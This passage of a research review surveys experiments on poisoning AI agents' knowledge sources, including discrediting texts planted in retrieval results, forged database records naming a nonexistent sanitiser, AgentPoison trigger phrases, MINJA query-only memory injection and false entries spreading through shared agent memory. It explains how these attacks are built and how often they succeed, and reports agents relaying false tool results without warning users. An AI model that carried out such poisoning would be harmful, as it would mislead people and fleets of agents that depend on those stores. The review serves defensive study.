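Because the discrediting text began with the question, the search returned it almost every time, an advantage the table doesn't show. The plain contradiction came up for only about 61.5% of questions in the designs that read search results directly. Korn separated this advantage from the effect of the wording by comparing the two attacks on questions where both texts had reached the system. Across all questions, the discrediting text's success rate against plain RAG was 50 percentage points higher than the plain contradiction's. About 32 of those points came from the wording and 18 from better retrieval. Against the searching agent, the gap was 35 points, of which 30 came from the wording.

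A likely explanation is that the wording weakens the agreement among the other passages as evidence. If nine passages give one answer and a tenth gives another, the nine are normally good evidence that the tenth is wrong. A plain contradiction leaves that evidence intact, but a passage that describes the usual answer as outdated weakens it, because the other nine could all be repeating an old mistake. Genuine updates look much the same. On the day a company replaces its chief executive, nearly every page about the company still names the previous one, and only the newest is correct.

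The searching agent's answers fit this explanation. When asked who became chief executive of Wipro in 2016, it found several documents naming Abidali Neemuchwala and one naming Rishad Premji, and correctly followed the majority. But 63% of its wrong answers repeated phrases typical of the attack, such as "latest data", compared with 34% of plain RAG's wrong answers. Searching more gave the agent more evidence to compare, but didn't stop it from accepting the attacker's reason for rejecting that evidence.

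The wording made no measurable difference for the debate system. Its aggregator reads the agents' answers rather than the passages, which may filter out the persuasive language and leave two competing claims.

### Why the debate system often failed to answer

The debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without an attack. In 29.6% of cases it listed several answers without choosing one, and in most of the others it gave none. Each agent sees only one passage, and a search that returns ten passages may find only a few that contain the answer. The other agents then have nothing useful to report, or report something else from their passage. The aggregator had to reconcile these answers and tended to list every claim that at least one document supported. During an attack, it once listed a false origin for the name Marilyn beside the true one, although the agents favoured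 the true one by seven to one.

Korn's version may have caused part of the problem, because it used a different model from the original and its agents read each other's full replies instead of summaries. MADAM-RAG's developers had reported much better accuracy, so the failure rate may not be typical of debate systems.

The success rates also include undecided answers, because Korn counted an attack as successful if the answer included the false claim and didn't settle on the correct one. Under the discrediting attack, the debate system gave an outright wrong answer to only 1.5% of the 921 questions, so nearly all the successes against it were answers that listed both claims. Plain RAG was outright wrong on 72.6%. The searching agent and the recursive system were each wrong on about 29%, although the recursive system made more mistakes of its own. An operator who can send undecided answers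 to a person would therefore have less reason to prefer the recursive system than the table suggests. But an undecided answer may be as harmful as a wrong one if a program takes the first answer in a list.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The experiment can't show why the recursive system did better. Its method of filtering and comparing passages may be better, or the false document may matter less as one passage in 2,600 than as one in ten. A fairer test would give the same passages to plain RAG, but about 90% of these large sets were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once. The recursive system also cost about 6 cents per question by Korn's estimate, roughly 150 times as much as plain RAG.

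GPT-5-mini had probably learned many of the answers in training, which would help it reject false ones. It wouldn't have learned a company's private records, so attacks on those might succeed more often. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 86.5% of a sample of 384. That is accurate enough to detect the large differences between designs, but not small ones.

The attacker in the experiment didn't know the design of the system that would read the document. An attacker who did could write a text to exploit that design, for example by addressing the debating agents directly. The measured success rates may therefore understate what a well-informed attacker could achieve. They may also overstate how well the attack works on stronger models. Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted poisoning much better than others.

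### A longer false story

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) replaces CorruptRAG's short dismissal with a story about how the accepted answer changed. Its texts include the correct answer, describe invented events that overturned it, and name institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In an example about who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the text states that older cast lists name Greg Wise, then claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected this to Hugh Grant.

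Lu and colleagues planted one text per question and tested four small Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches. It beat every older attack they compared it with in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, and tied with CorruptRAG in the other.

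The setting was much easier for the attacker than Korn's. The collection for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, so almost half of what the models read was planted, including texts written for other questions. The ranking of the attacks is also uncertain, because each figure comes from a single run and different attacks may have faced different questions. In another run with one of the Llama models and apparently the same settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 71% of Natural Questions items instead of 88%. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best older attack, which was never more than 11 points. The experiment shows more convincingly that a coherent false story can mislead small models than that such a story works better than a short one.

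The same attack can have very different success rates in different studies. CorruptRAG's template version succeeded on 47% to 58% of Natural Questions items in Lu and colleagues' tests, compared with at least 89% in Zhang and colleagues' tests on larger models. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by these success rates, because studies differ in their targets and in how much access they give the attacker.

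### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent that searches many times has more chances to catch a false document. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested this with 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard puzzles that describe a person or thing through several clues. The planted answers were plausible because they were mistakes that leading models had made on the same questions. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two OpenAI models with freely available weights.

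In the controlled tests, the researchers put a false document directly into the agents' search results. The agents then gave the planted answer to about 80% of questions, whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. After seeing the document, they searched less and mainly looked for confirmation of its claim. Often they found none and gave the planted answer anyway. They also reported higher confidence than without the attack, so an operator who sends only low-confidence answers to a person for review would miss most of these errors.

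In a more realistic test, the agents searched a collection in which the false documents were mixed with more than 100,000 genuine ones. With one planted document per question, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If agents that found the planted document accepted its answer 80% of the time, as in the controlled tests, the larger model must have found it on about 29% of the questions. The attacker's main obstacle was therefore probably getting the document retrieved, whereas in Korn's experiment the search nearly always returned the discrediting text. The difference may arise because an agent tends to look up the clues in a BrowseComp question one at a time, so no single search matches the whole document.

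The attack also sometimes worked when no single planted document fitted the whole question. When the researchers planted three documents per question, each supporting just one clue, the larger model gave the planted answer 18.5% of the time.

These agents were usually wrong even without an attack, so there was often no correct answer for the false documents to replace. Accuracy fell by about 13 points while 22.9% of answers matched the planted one, which suggests that many attacks replaced one wrong answer with another. Given where the planted answers came from, some agents might also have produced them without an attack. Salesforce sells AI agents, and its article promotes its own protective software, but the experimental design is clear enough for others to repeat.

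### One question and one system at a time

In all these experiments, researchers score a system's answers to many questions and average the scores. The average doesn't show how many agents in a fleet one document would mislead. A success rate of 80% could mean that each document misleads about 80 out of 100 agents, or that four out of five documents mislead every agent and the fifth misleads none.

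Korn's data are the closest thing to a measurement of shared failure. The discrediting text succeeded against all four designs on 119 of the 921 questions, or 12.9%. By this reference's calculation, about 49 would be expected if the designs had failed independently. All four resisted the text on 114 questions, compared with about 30 expected. The questions on which all four failed tended to have short answers, such as a name or a date, which may be easier to replace with a believable alternative. Version numbers are short answers too. However, all four designs ran on the same model, so the overlap could come from the model as well as from the documents.

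In most of the experiments, the attacker also knows more than a real one might, because the planted text contains the exact question or was written to fit it. Xu and colleagues found that 14 of 15 studies devoted to evaluating RAG security mainly use questions fixed in advance. But a fleet of agents gains only a little protection if its agents word the same question differently. After Zou and colleagues had a model reword the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. In a similar test on MS MARCO, the success rate of CorruptRAG's template version fell from 92% to 74%.

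Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that the planted texts did not target. The texts appeared in the search results for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. One document can therefore mislead a fleet only about a question that many of its agents ask.

In every experiment, the researchers put their documents straight into the collection or the search results, so the success rates apply only to attackers who have already got past any review. If a reviewer stops nine planted documents out of ten, an attack with an 80% success rate misleads the system on 8% of attempts. The experiments also ended once the system gave an answer, so no agent installed a package or sent a payment, and no curator had a chance to notice the false document and delete it.

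The attackers in these experiments could add documents but not change existing ones, so any correct passages remained in the collection. An attacker who edits the only record of a fact, for example in a structured database that agents query through tools, leaves no correct version there.

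## Experiments on agents that query a poisoned database

A false record in a structured database doesn't have to outrank genuine ones in a search, as a planted document does. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested how agents respond to such records, using the 42-million-entry database in which they had also planted the fake version of identity-client. The database lists the functions in an organisation's software, which functions call each other and which libraries each project uses.

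### A security check that did not exist

The main experiment concerns SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, such as a search box, and the program passes them to its database. A program can guard against this with a sanitiser, a function that removes any input the database might mistake for a command.

Before the attack, an agent searched the database for a function that handles users' requests. It found no record and correctly answered that it couldn't confirm that anything sanitised the input. The researchers then added three linked records: the request handler, a sanitiser named ValidateAndSanitizeInput, and a function that runs the database query. The sanitiser didn't exist in the organisation's code, but the agent followed the links and concluded that the risk of SQL injection appeared to be mitigated. In a real security review, the same mistake could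 leave a vulnerability unfixed.

In a follow-up, the agent could also search work items, the records in which developers log their tasks. None mentioned the sanitiser, but the agent kept its conclusion, reasoning that developers don't log every change. That explanation has some merit, because a missing log entry is only weak evidence that a function doesn't exist.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues then tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each. Each model had one tool, which queried the database, and the prompt told it to use that tool to check whether SQL injection was mitigated. To keep the trials alike, the tool ignored the wording of the query and always returned the same false records. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in all the other 269. The results were the same when the tool queried a live poisoned database, and all nine models also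 accepted the fake version of identity-client in another 270 trials.

### What the 269 trials cover

The trials repeat one question with one set of false records. Each model responds consistently to that forgery, but the trials are weak evidence of how many other false claims the model would accept. The trials with identity-client add a second forgery, though two forgeries still cover only a small sample of the facts in such a database.

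The 100% figure also depends on how the researchers classified the answers. They first classed six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as mixed, because the model accepted the claim but added caveats. They later counted these as acceptance, since the caveats didn't question the data. If the mixed answers don't count as acceptance, the model's acceptance rate is 80%, and the other eight models remain at 100%. Counting them as acceptance is right for a program that acts on a yes or a no.

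The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. The main prompt asked for a yes or a no. When the researchers instead asked three models to analyse the function's security, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55%. Most of the time the models hedged rather than detecting the forgery, and a hedged answer may still lead a reader to believe the false claim. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that agents mostly ask direct questions, but they don't measure this. An agent that looks up the current version of a library is certainly asking a direct question.

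The forgery also had to look plausible. None of three models accepted the sanitiser when it had a name like hack_sanitize_v2. They accepted it in 15% to 32% of trials when it had a sensible name but also a clue such as the wrong file extension. They accepted it every time when it had a name that followed the organisation's conventions and a reference to the web-security body OWASP. An attacker can learn the naming conventions by reading the database, so this requirement isn't a serious obstacle.

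When the researchers planted examples of plainly insecure code and presented them as the organisation's established practice, models accepted them in no more than 20% of trials. The models could identify the code as dangerous from general knowledge, but they have no similar way to detect a false version number or the name of a missing function.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models with people. A human analyst who saw only the same three records might well have accepted them too, in which case the experiment would show a weakness of the database rather than one specific to language models. All nine models are also out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has released Gemini 4.

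### Newer models and other tools

Later experiments found less deference, but still a lot. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. They replaced the right answer in the tools' results with a plausible wrong one before the model saw it. For each tool, they counted how often the model repeated the wrong answer, both overall and on items it had got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

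| Tool | Repeated the false result | Repeated it on items the model could get right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is better evidence of misplaced trust than the first, because a model that can't answer a question on its own has little choice but to use its tool. For example, all 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving a false search result.

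Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the search questions. These stronger models repeated the false answer 49% to 59% of the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The questions were about public facts, so the models had a chance to notice an error. In the sanitiser experiment, no model could have known in advance which functions existed in the private code, which may explain much of the difference between 100% in that experiment and about half in this one.

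Here too, models repeated plausible answers from the altered search results more often (68.0% of the time) than unrelated ones, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor (12.6%).

In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning to the user. Yet two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the cases where they reported a false calculation, and they had usually written down the correct value too. An operator who reads only the final answers would miss these conflicts, so a monitor that also reads the reasoning could be useful. It would help less with models such as GPT-5.4-mini, whose reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in only 4% of such cases.

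Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied agents that analyse small tables of business data. In one task, the agent had to find the store with the highest revenue. The tool returned the correct amount, $450,000, but attached it to the wrong store. The table was correct and only the first relevant result was false, so an agent that looked again could find the right answer. Even so, the success rate of agents running on an OpenAI model fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent.

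Simply retrying the task helped a lot, because the second attempt usually received correct data. But when Tao and Yin also falsified later results, some agents checked the answer and still adopted the wrong one. A poisoned store is more like the latter case, because a repeated lookup returns the same false record.

It is unclear whether more capable models defer to tools more or less. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave models a tool that predicts the subject of a scientific paper from its text and citations. Among models large enough to use the tool, agreement with its predictions rose with size, from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. The tool was often wrong. It could report a score that flags likely errors, but in 83% of cases the largest model read the prediction and made no further call. All these models belonged to one family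 and were very small by current standards. Yang and colleagues compared larger, newer models and found that the bigger ones generally followed false results less often, although not with every tool.

Models can also trust their tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports an audit of more than 32,000 mathematics problems, in which 40% to 60% of wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and its tool's output. In more than half of the conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning. Mathematics is unusual because a model can work out the answer itself, which it can't do for a version number.

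Agents can trust a fact-checking tool too much. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the evidence described something physically impossible given the locations involved, but none of eleven models objected. Gemini 3 Flash ran a verification tool that compared only the timestamps, and then treated the evidence as sound. Agents could make the same mistake with a knowledge base that marks entries as verified after checking only their format.

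### The same claim as pasted text and as a tool result

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also pasted the claim about the sanitiser directly into the prompt. GPT-5.1 rejected it in all 30 trials, but accepted it in all 30 when the database tool returned it. A developer who tested GPT-5.1 only with pasted text would have concluded that the attack didn't work. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim nearly every time with either method.

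One explanation is that models learn to treat tool results as facts. However, the two tests also differed in format, since the pasted version summarised the chain of functions in a sentence, while the tool returned structured records. GPT-5.1 also didn't always resist pasted text. In a separate set of trials, it accepted the pasted claim every time when the names of the false records began with SecurityTest_V2_, even though one would expect a label like that to make a model more suspicious. The researchers had added the label to make the records easy to delete.

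A more detailed test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went against the explanation. The model accepted the claim every time when it appeared in the user's message or in a tool result in JSON, a common format for structured data. When the tool returned plain text, the model accepted the claim between 40% and 100% of the time, depending on the rest of the prompt.

Results from other researchers are also mixed. In a comparison of six models, Yang and colleagues found that false search results were about as persuasive when the user supplied them (77%) as when a tool did (75%). But models repeated 40% of false calculations that came from running code, and only 2% of those that the user supplied. This may be because models redo a sum that they receive as text but don't recheck the output of code that they wrote and ran.

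In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an invented task in which it could either find the colour code assigned to an item or decline to answer. When a tool result gave a false code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. It never adopted a false code when the only source was a statement in one of its own earlier messages. In a third test, Bronder told the model in the prompt that there were two records, one from a tool and one in ordinary text, and that it should inspect both. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool, and in all 60 when it came from the text.

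In these results, whether the prompt presents a claim as a record worth consulting seems to matter at least as much as whether the claim arrives through a tool or as text. They don't support a general rule that models trust tools more than text. But an operator shouldn't rely on a test with pasted text if the agents will receive their data through a tool.

### Testing defences against the false records

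The table shows what happened when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried to remove each of their five conditions for a vulnerable store.

| Condition | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents query the store | None, short of giving up the store | Not applicable |
| Write access is loose | Read-only connection for agents | Blocks changes made through that connection |
| Entries have no provenance | Showing the agent earlier versions | Exposed a new record but not an edited one |
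| Agents take results as true | Warnings and general scepticism | Warnings had no effect, and scepticism flagged clean data equally often |
| Nobody compares the store with the authoritative source | A second tool that searches the source code | Acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% |

Making the agents' shared database session read-only takes little work and doesn't depend on which model they run. But it leaves other write paths open, such as the import job and the administrators' accounts, and stops agents from adding useful entries.

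The second tool let three models search the source code as well as the database, and the search showed that the sanitiser didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never simply accepted the database's version, while GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight valid trials. Most often, the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended investigating it. An attacker would also have to plant a matching function in the source code, where other developers review changes.

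The test was small, with at most ten valid trials per model, and the second tool gave an unusually clear answer. In the earlier follow-up, by contrast, the work items just didn't mention the sanitiser, and the agent explained away the omission. A second source therefore helps most when it can directly contradict a false entry. Bronder found something similar when Claude Opus 5 had a reliable tool for checking colour codes. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code. In both experiments the check was free and the second source was right, which won't always be true in practice.

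Change history helped detect records the attacker had added, but not existing records the attacker had edited. An agent that could see that the sanitiser was absent from an earlier version of the database flagged it as suspicious. To test edits, the researchers showed three models an old version in which a function had no protection against SQL injection and a new version in which it was protected. The models accepted the change in 88 of 89 valid trials, understandably, since a genuine repair would look the same. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest checking whether the source code changed at the same time, but they didn't test this.

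Warnings in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, had no measurable effect. The warnings told models to verify every tool response or to treat outside data as possibly compromised. The models acknowledged the warnings in their reasoning but still accepted the false records.

Prompting models to be sceptical in general changed their answers without making them more accurate. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it to look again for unreliable data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then raised doubts about the records in every trial, whether they were poisoned or clean. GPT-5-mini did so in 96.7% of trials with either kind of record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%. Because each model doubted clean records as often as poisoned ones, its doubts did not help identify the poisoned ones. For example, if one record in a thousand is false, one flagged record in a thousand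 will be false too.

A more specific question was much more effective. When the researchers asked whether an attacker could have planted ValidateAndSanitizeInput, the three models changed their answers in 97% to 100% of the trials with the database tool. But a defender would already have to have found the false record to ask about it by name. The researchers also don't report how often models change their answers when asked the same question about a genuine record, and a leading question might well have that effect.

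Labels on individual entries have reduced the use of false information only modestly at best. Yang and colleagues marked false search results as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label. The models still repeated 70% of them, compared with 75% without labels. In Bronder's first test, a wrapper that marked the record as unchecked didn't reduce the adoption of false codes, but it lowered the model's use of correct ones from 11 out of 12 to 3 out of 12.

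The number of other systems that meet the five conditions is uncertain. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues judged from public documentation that the code-search platform Sourcegraph and its assistant Cody meet all five, and that three similar products meet some fully and others in part. They didn't attack any of these products. The original database still met all five conditions when they re-examined it after their experiments.

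### What an agent can check for itself

The source-code search worked because it gave agents a way to refute the false claim. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) makes this the basis of a more general account. It studies security agents, which look for weaknesses in software and try to exploit them, as companies hire human testers to do. These agents consult write-ups in which researchers explain how they broke into a system. Park and colleagues wrote false ones, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. A typical one admitted that an attack should work in theory but claimed that some outside component prevented it in practice.

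An agent that believes this may dismiss a real weakness, waste time on one that doesn't exist, or carry out the right attack incorrectly. If the agent is testing a company's systems, the company may then leave a real weakness unfixed.

Park and colleagues tested the write-ups on 11 puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests and on 11 real vulnerabilities. They mainly used two generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and tried some of the puzzles on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. From the results they drew what they call the verification boundary, which sorts claims into three levels:

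1. The agent can check the claim against material it has, such as the program's source code. Agents reliably rejected false claims of this kind once they had examined the evidence.
2. The material doesn't settle the question, but the model knows enough from its training to judge the claim. The newer Claude model rejected some of these claims that the older one had accepted.
3. Neither the material nor the model's knowledge is enough. The claim may concern how a particular version of a component behaves when it runs. Every model tested accepted false claims of this kind.

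The contrast was clearest for the real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false write-ups about three old, well-documented ones, including Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. It accepted the false write-ups about seven of the eight vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about a flaw in the database software Redis, because it knew how the affected component worked. An earlier Claude model had accepted the same write-up.

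The boundary is only partly a prediction, because Park and colleagues assigned the levels for the real vulnerabilities partly according to whether the model had accepted the claim. Acceptance would therefore tend to match the levels anyway. A stronger test would have other people sort the claims before any model saw them. There were also few cases, and in many tests the researchers gave the agent the false write-up directly or removed correct ones that would have competed with it. Still, the basic idea is plausible and fits the other experiments.

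Access to an independent source helps to explain why instructions to verify work in some experiments and fail in others. Park and colleagues told agents to separate claims they could verify from claims they couldn't. On five puzzles, acceptance of the false write-up fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero. These agents could check claims against the puzzle's source code. The models that ignored warnings about the false sanitiser apparently had nothing to consult except the poisoned database. Yang and colleagues also told models to verify suspicious results with further tool calls, but those calls went to the same corrupted tools. The instruction reduced repetition of false results by only 4 to 10 percentage points.

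Similarly, consulting several write-ups substantially reduced acceptance of a false one when correct write-ups were available, but not when the false one was the only account of the vulnerability.

### The newest facts are the hardest to refute

An agent most needs a knowledge store for facts that its model didn't learn in training, and it is least able to recognise falsehoods about those same facts. If version 4.2 of a library was current when the model's training data ended, the agent can't tell from its model alone whether an entry for version 4.3 describes a real release.

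Yang and colleagues found this pattern in two of their tests. When a second model supplied false summaries of scientific papers, agents repeated the false claim for 24% of papers published before their training data ended and 55% of papers published afterwards. In web searches, they repeated false answers to 60% of questions whose answers never change and 77% of those whose answers change quickly. Both differences are much smaller than the jump from 0% to 100% in the tests with real vulnerabilities. Even on facts that never change, models often repeated a false result despite knowing the answer.

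Telling an agent to trust its own knowledge over the store would protect some older facts, but an agent that rejected every entry contradicting its training would also reject the genuine updates the store exists to provide. Yang and colleagues measured a mild form of this trade-off. When they told models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the rate at which the models repeated false answers fell from 75% to 68%, but their accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94% to 91%.

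An attacker can take advantage of this by posting a false write-up in the first days after someone discloses a vulnerability. At that point there may be no official guidance and few independent accounts, so a single write-up can make up most of the available evidence. It becomes easier to refute as better sources appear. But security agents are most useful in those early days, and restricting them to established sources would leave them with little to read. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent look for more evidence or refer the decision to a person when its plan depends on a claim it can't verify.

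Newer models will know more of today's facts, as the Redis case shows, but by then the store will contain even newer facts. Better access to evidence could help more. An agent could check a claim about the component's behaviour by running it and observing what it does. None of the agents in Park and colleagues' tests tried this.

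## Experiments on false entries that spread through shared agent memory

In the experiments with planted documents and false database records, the agents only read their stores. When agents also write to their store, as in Mozilla.ai's cq, they can create a write-back loop. An agent reads a false entry, relies on it in its work and records the result. The next agent then finds what looks like a second source for the false claim.

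### How one false entry gains five confirmations

Suppose an attacker adds one record to a company's store, giving the current version of identity-client as 99.0.1. Over the next day, five agents use it:

1. An agent upgrades the billing project and logs that it now runs version 99.0.1, the current release.
2. Another agent compiles a weekly summary from the logs and includes the upgrade.
3. A third writes an upgrade guide for other teams, citing the log and the summary.
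4. A fourth, whose job is to check old entries, finds that the log, the summary and the guide all agree with the attacker's record. It adds a note confirming the record.
5. A fifth answers a developer's question about the current version and saves the answer for reuse.

An agent that now searches the store finds the attacker's record and five others that agree with it, each from a different agent. None of the five agents checked the package registry, so all six records come from one source. A rule that accepts any claim with three supporting records would accept the attacker's claim. If a curator deletes the attacker's record, the other five remain.

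Lists of threats, such as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, have for some time included false entries that spread through shared memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes four ways the memory shared by a fleet of agents can fail. For example, one agent may update a customer's address while another keeps using the old one. Such lists help designers decide what to test, but experiments are needed to measure how often an attack works.

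### AgentPoison and MINJA

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked three agents that look up past cases or passages before they act. One plans a car's movements, one answers questions from Wikipedia passages, and one works with hospital records. The attacker adds a few false cases to the memory and chooses a short trigger phrase. If a request contains the phrase, the search returns the false cases. Otherwise, the agent behaves normally. A program searches for a suitable phrase by repeatedly swapping words to make the encoder place all requests containing the phrase close together and far from ordinary requests.

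Two to 20 false cases were enough for the attack to work in memories of roughly 700 to 23,000 entries. On average, the search returned only false cases for 81.2% of the requests that contained the trigger. The attacker's intended final harm, such as a collision, followed in 62.6%. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the figure for final harm.

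Even 62.6% may overstate the attack's effect, because the paper doesn't report how often the same harm occurred without an attack. In one test of the hospital agent, the search nearly always returned the false cases, but the agent then took the attacker's action only 7.7% of the time. The attack still counted as successful 68.9% of the time. Without an attack, this agent got about 67% of its tasks wrong, so many of the counted successes may have been errors it would have made anyway.

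The attacker also needs a lot of access. They must be able to write to the memory and get the trigger into someone's request. The main method requires a copy of the encoder too, although phrases found with one encoder often worked on others. An attacker who wants to mislead a whole fleet of agents about a version number doesn't need a trigger, because they want every agent that asks to get the false answer.

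Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker may not need write access to an agent's memory, because the agent can write the poisoned records itself. Their attack, MINJA, works on an agent that keeps one memory of past requests for all its users. Posing as an ordinary user, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false remark that A's data is now under patient B. The agent repeats the remark in its reasoning and stores the request and the reasoning as an example for later. The attacker asks again with shorter and shorter remarks, until the agent makes the false link from its own stored examples. When another user asks about patient A, the agent may find those examples and look up patient B.

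Dong and colleagues tested a hospital agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answers exam questions. On average, the agents produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests and followed it for 76.8% of later requests about the targeted subject. The rate at which they followed it ranged from 57% when the attack swapped one patient for another to 99% for a shopping agent.

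The memories were almost empty at the start, and the attacker typically made 15 requests among 50 ordinary ones. When ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping one patient for another fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but success rates in two other tests stayed above 80%. A large store may make the attack less effective, depending on how closely its genuine entries match the question.

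### What the loop adds to the original error

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared store for six rounds. The facts were fictional, so no model could have learned them in training. In each round, the agents read their assigned sources and the store, then proposed claims, and an admission rule determined which claims were added. A separate reader then answered a question using only the store. The researchers repeated this with three small open models and Claude Opus 5.

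When the store held one false claim and no true one, the reader repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases. This mostly shows that models repeat a claim when they have no other source. When the store also held a true claim, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases. With three or more false claims beside a true one, it did so in 42% of cases. This is consistent with repetition making a false claim more convincing, but there were only 24 such cases.

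To isolate the loop's effect, the researchers admitted every claim to the store and ran 60 scenarios with and without letting the agents read it. Claude Opus 5 agents proposed 8.3 claims per run when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't, so about three quarters of their claims had followed from reading it. But without that access, the number of false claims entering the store only fell from 28 to 27, and the reader gave the false answer 23% of the time instead of 27%. The loop produced a lot of agreement but added little error because the agents' own sources had already introduced the false claims.

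*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger simulation. Agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a shared collection of web pages. Some had orders to promote a false claim, and honest agents that accepted it published articles supporting it. In the worst case, 96.0% of honest agents accepted the false claims. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents never published anything, so the claims could spread without their articles.

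False corroboration should matter more when a store admits or ranks claims by how much support they have. Li and colleagues tested whether rules can detect copies, but not whether the loop's extra agreement gets more falsehoods past a rule based on support. For the copy test, they gave one agent a false source and a copy of it, and measured how often the reader repeated the falsehood.

| Rule for adding a claim to the store | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official record |
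|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Let a language model decide | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Require two sources that are not near-duplicates | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Require an official source | 0% | 0% | 70% |

A reworded copy of a source could pass as a second source, and language models reword text constantly. Requiring an official source worked, but failed when the false copy had an official label. Asking agents to name the stored claims they relied on could not replace detecting copies, because agents running on the Qwen model named none for any of the 78 claims they made in the main scenarios.

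In another test on two of the models, the researchers gave the two-source rule perfect information about which sources were copies. The rule then rejected every copy, true or false, but it admitted a false claim in 95% of runs in which two independent sources made it. Perfect copy detection would expose the five confirmations of version 99.0.1 as copies, but it can't establish whether a claim with independent support is true.

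### A store that ends up almost all true or almost all false

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran the loop for longer with a single agent. In the main test, the store began with ten records of an invented company figure, nine of which gave the same slightly wrong number. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store. No records were removed.

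Of 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones, and only eight in between, so the average across runs would give an operator a poor idea of any one store. A small difference could decide the outcome. In two runs with the same model, seven of the first eight records the agent read were false. In one run, the agent gave the true figure anyway, and the store ended up 6.9% false. In the other, it repeated the false figure, and the store ended up 99.4% false.

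A check that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority of records made the problem worse once most records were false, because it rejected corrections. The store ended up about 99% false with every model. Early corrections helped more than late ones. When the researchers replaced 15 of the agent's 150 answers with the truth, 20% of runs ended mostly false if the true answers came first, 33% if they were spread out and 40% if they came last, compared with 47% without them. These figures come from 15 runs per schedule, but a repetition with 220 gave the same order.

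A store with nine false records out of ten is a much worse starting point than a store with one planted entry among many. When only one of the ten initial records was false, switching the agent from random retrieval to similarity search changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

### Cached answers

Many services save a model's answers in a semantic cache and reuse them for similar questions, which avoids running the model again. The cache uses an encoder to determine whether two questions are similar enough. If the fifth agent's answer about identity-client is cached, other agents that ask about the version may receive 99.0.1 without any model processing the evidence, even after a curator has corrected the knowledge store.

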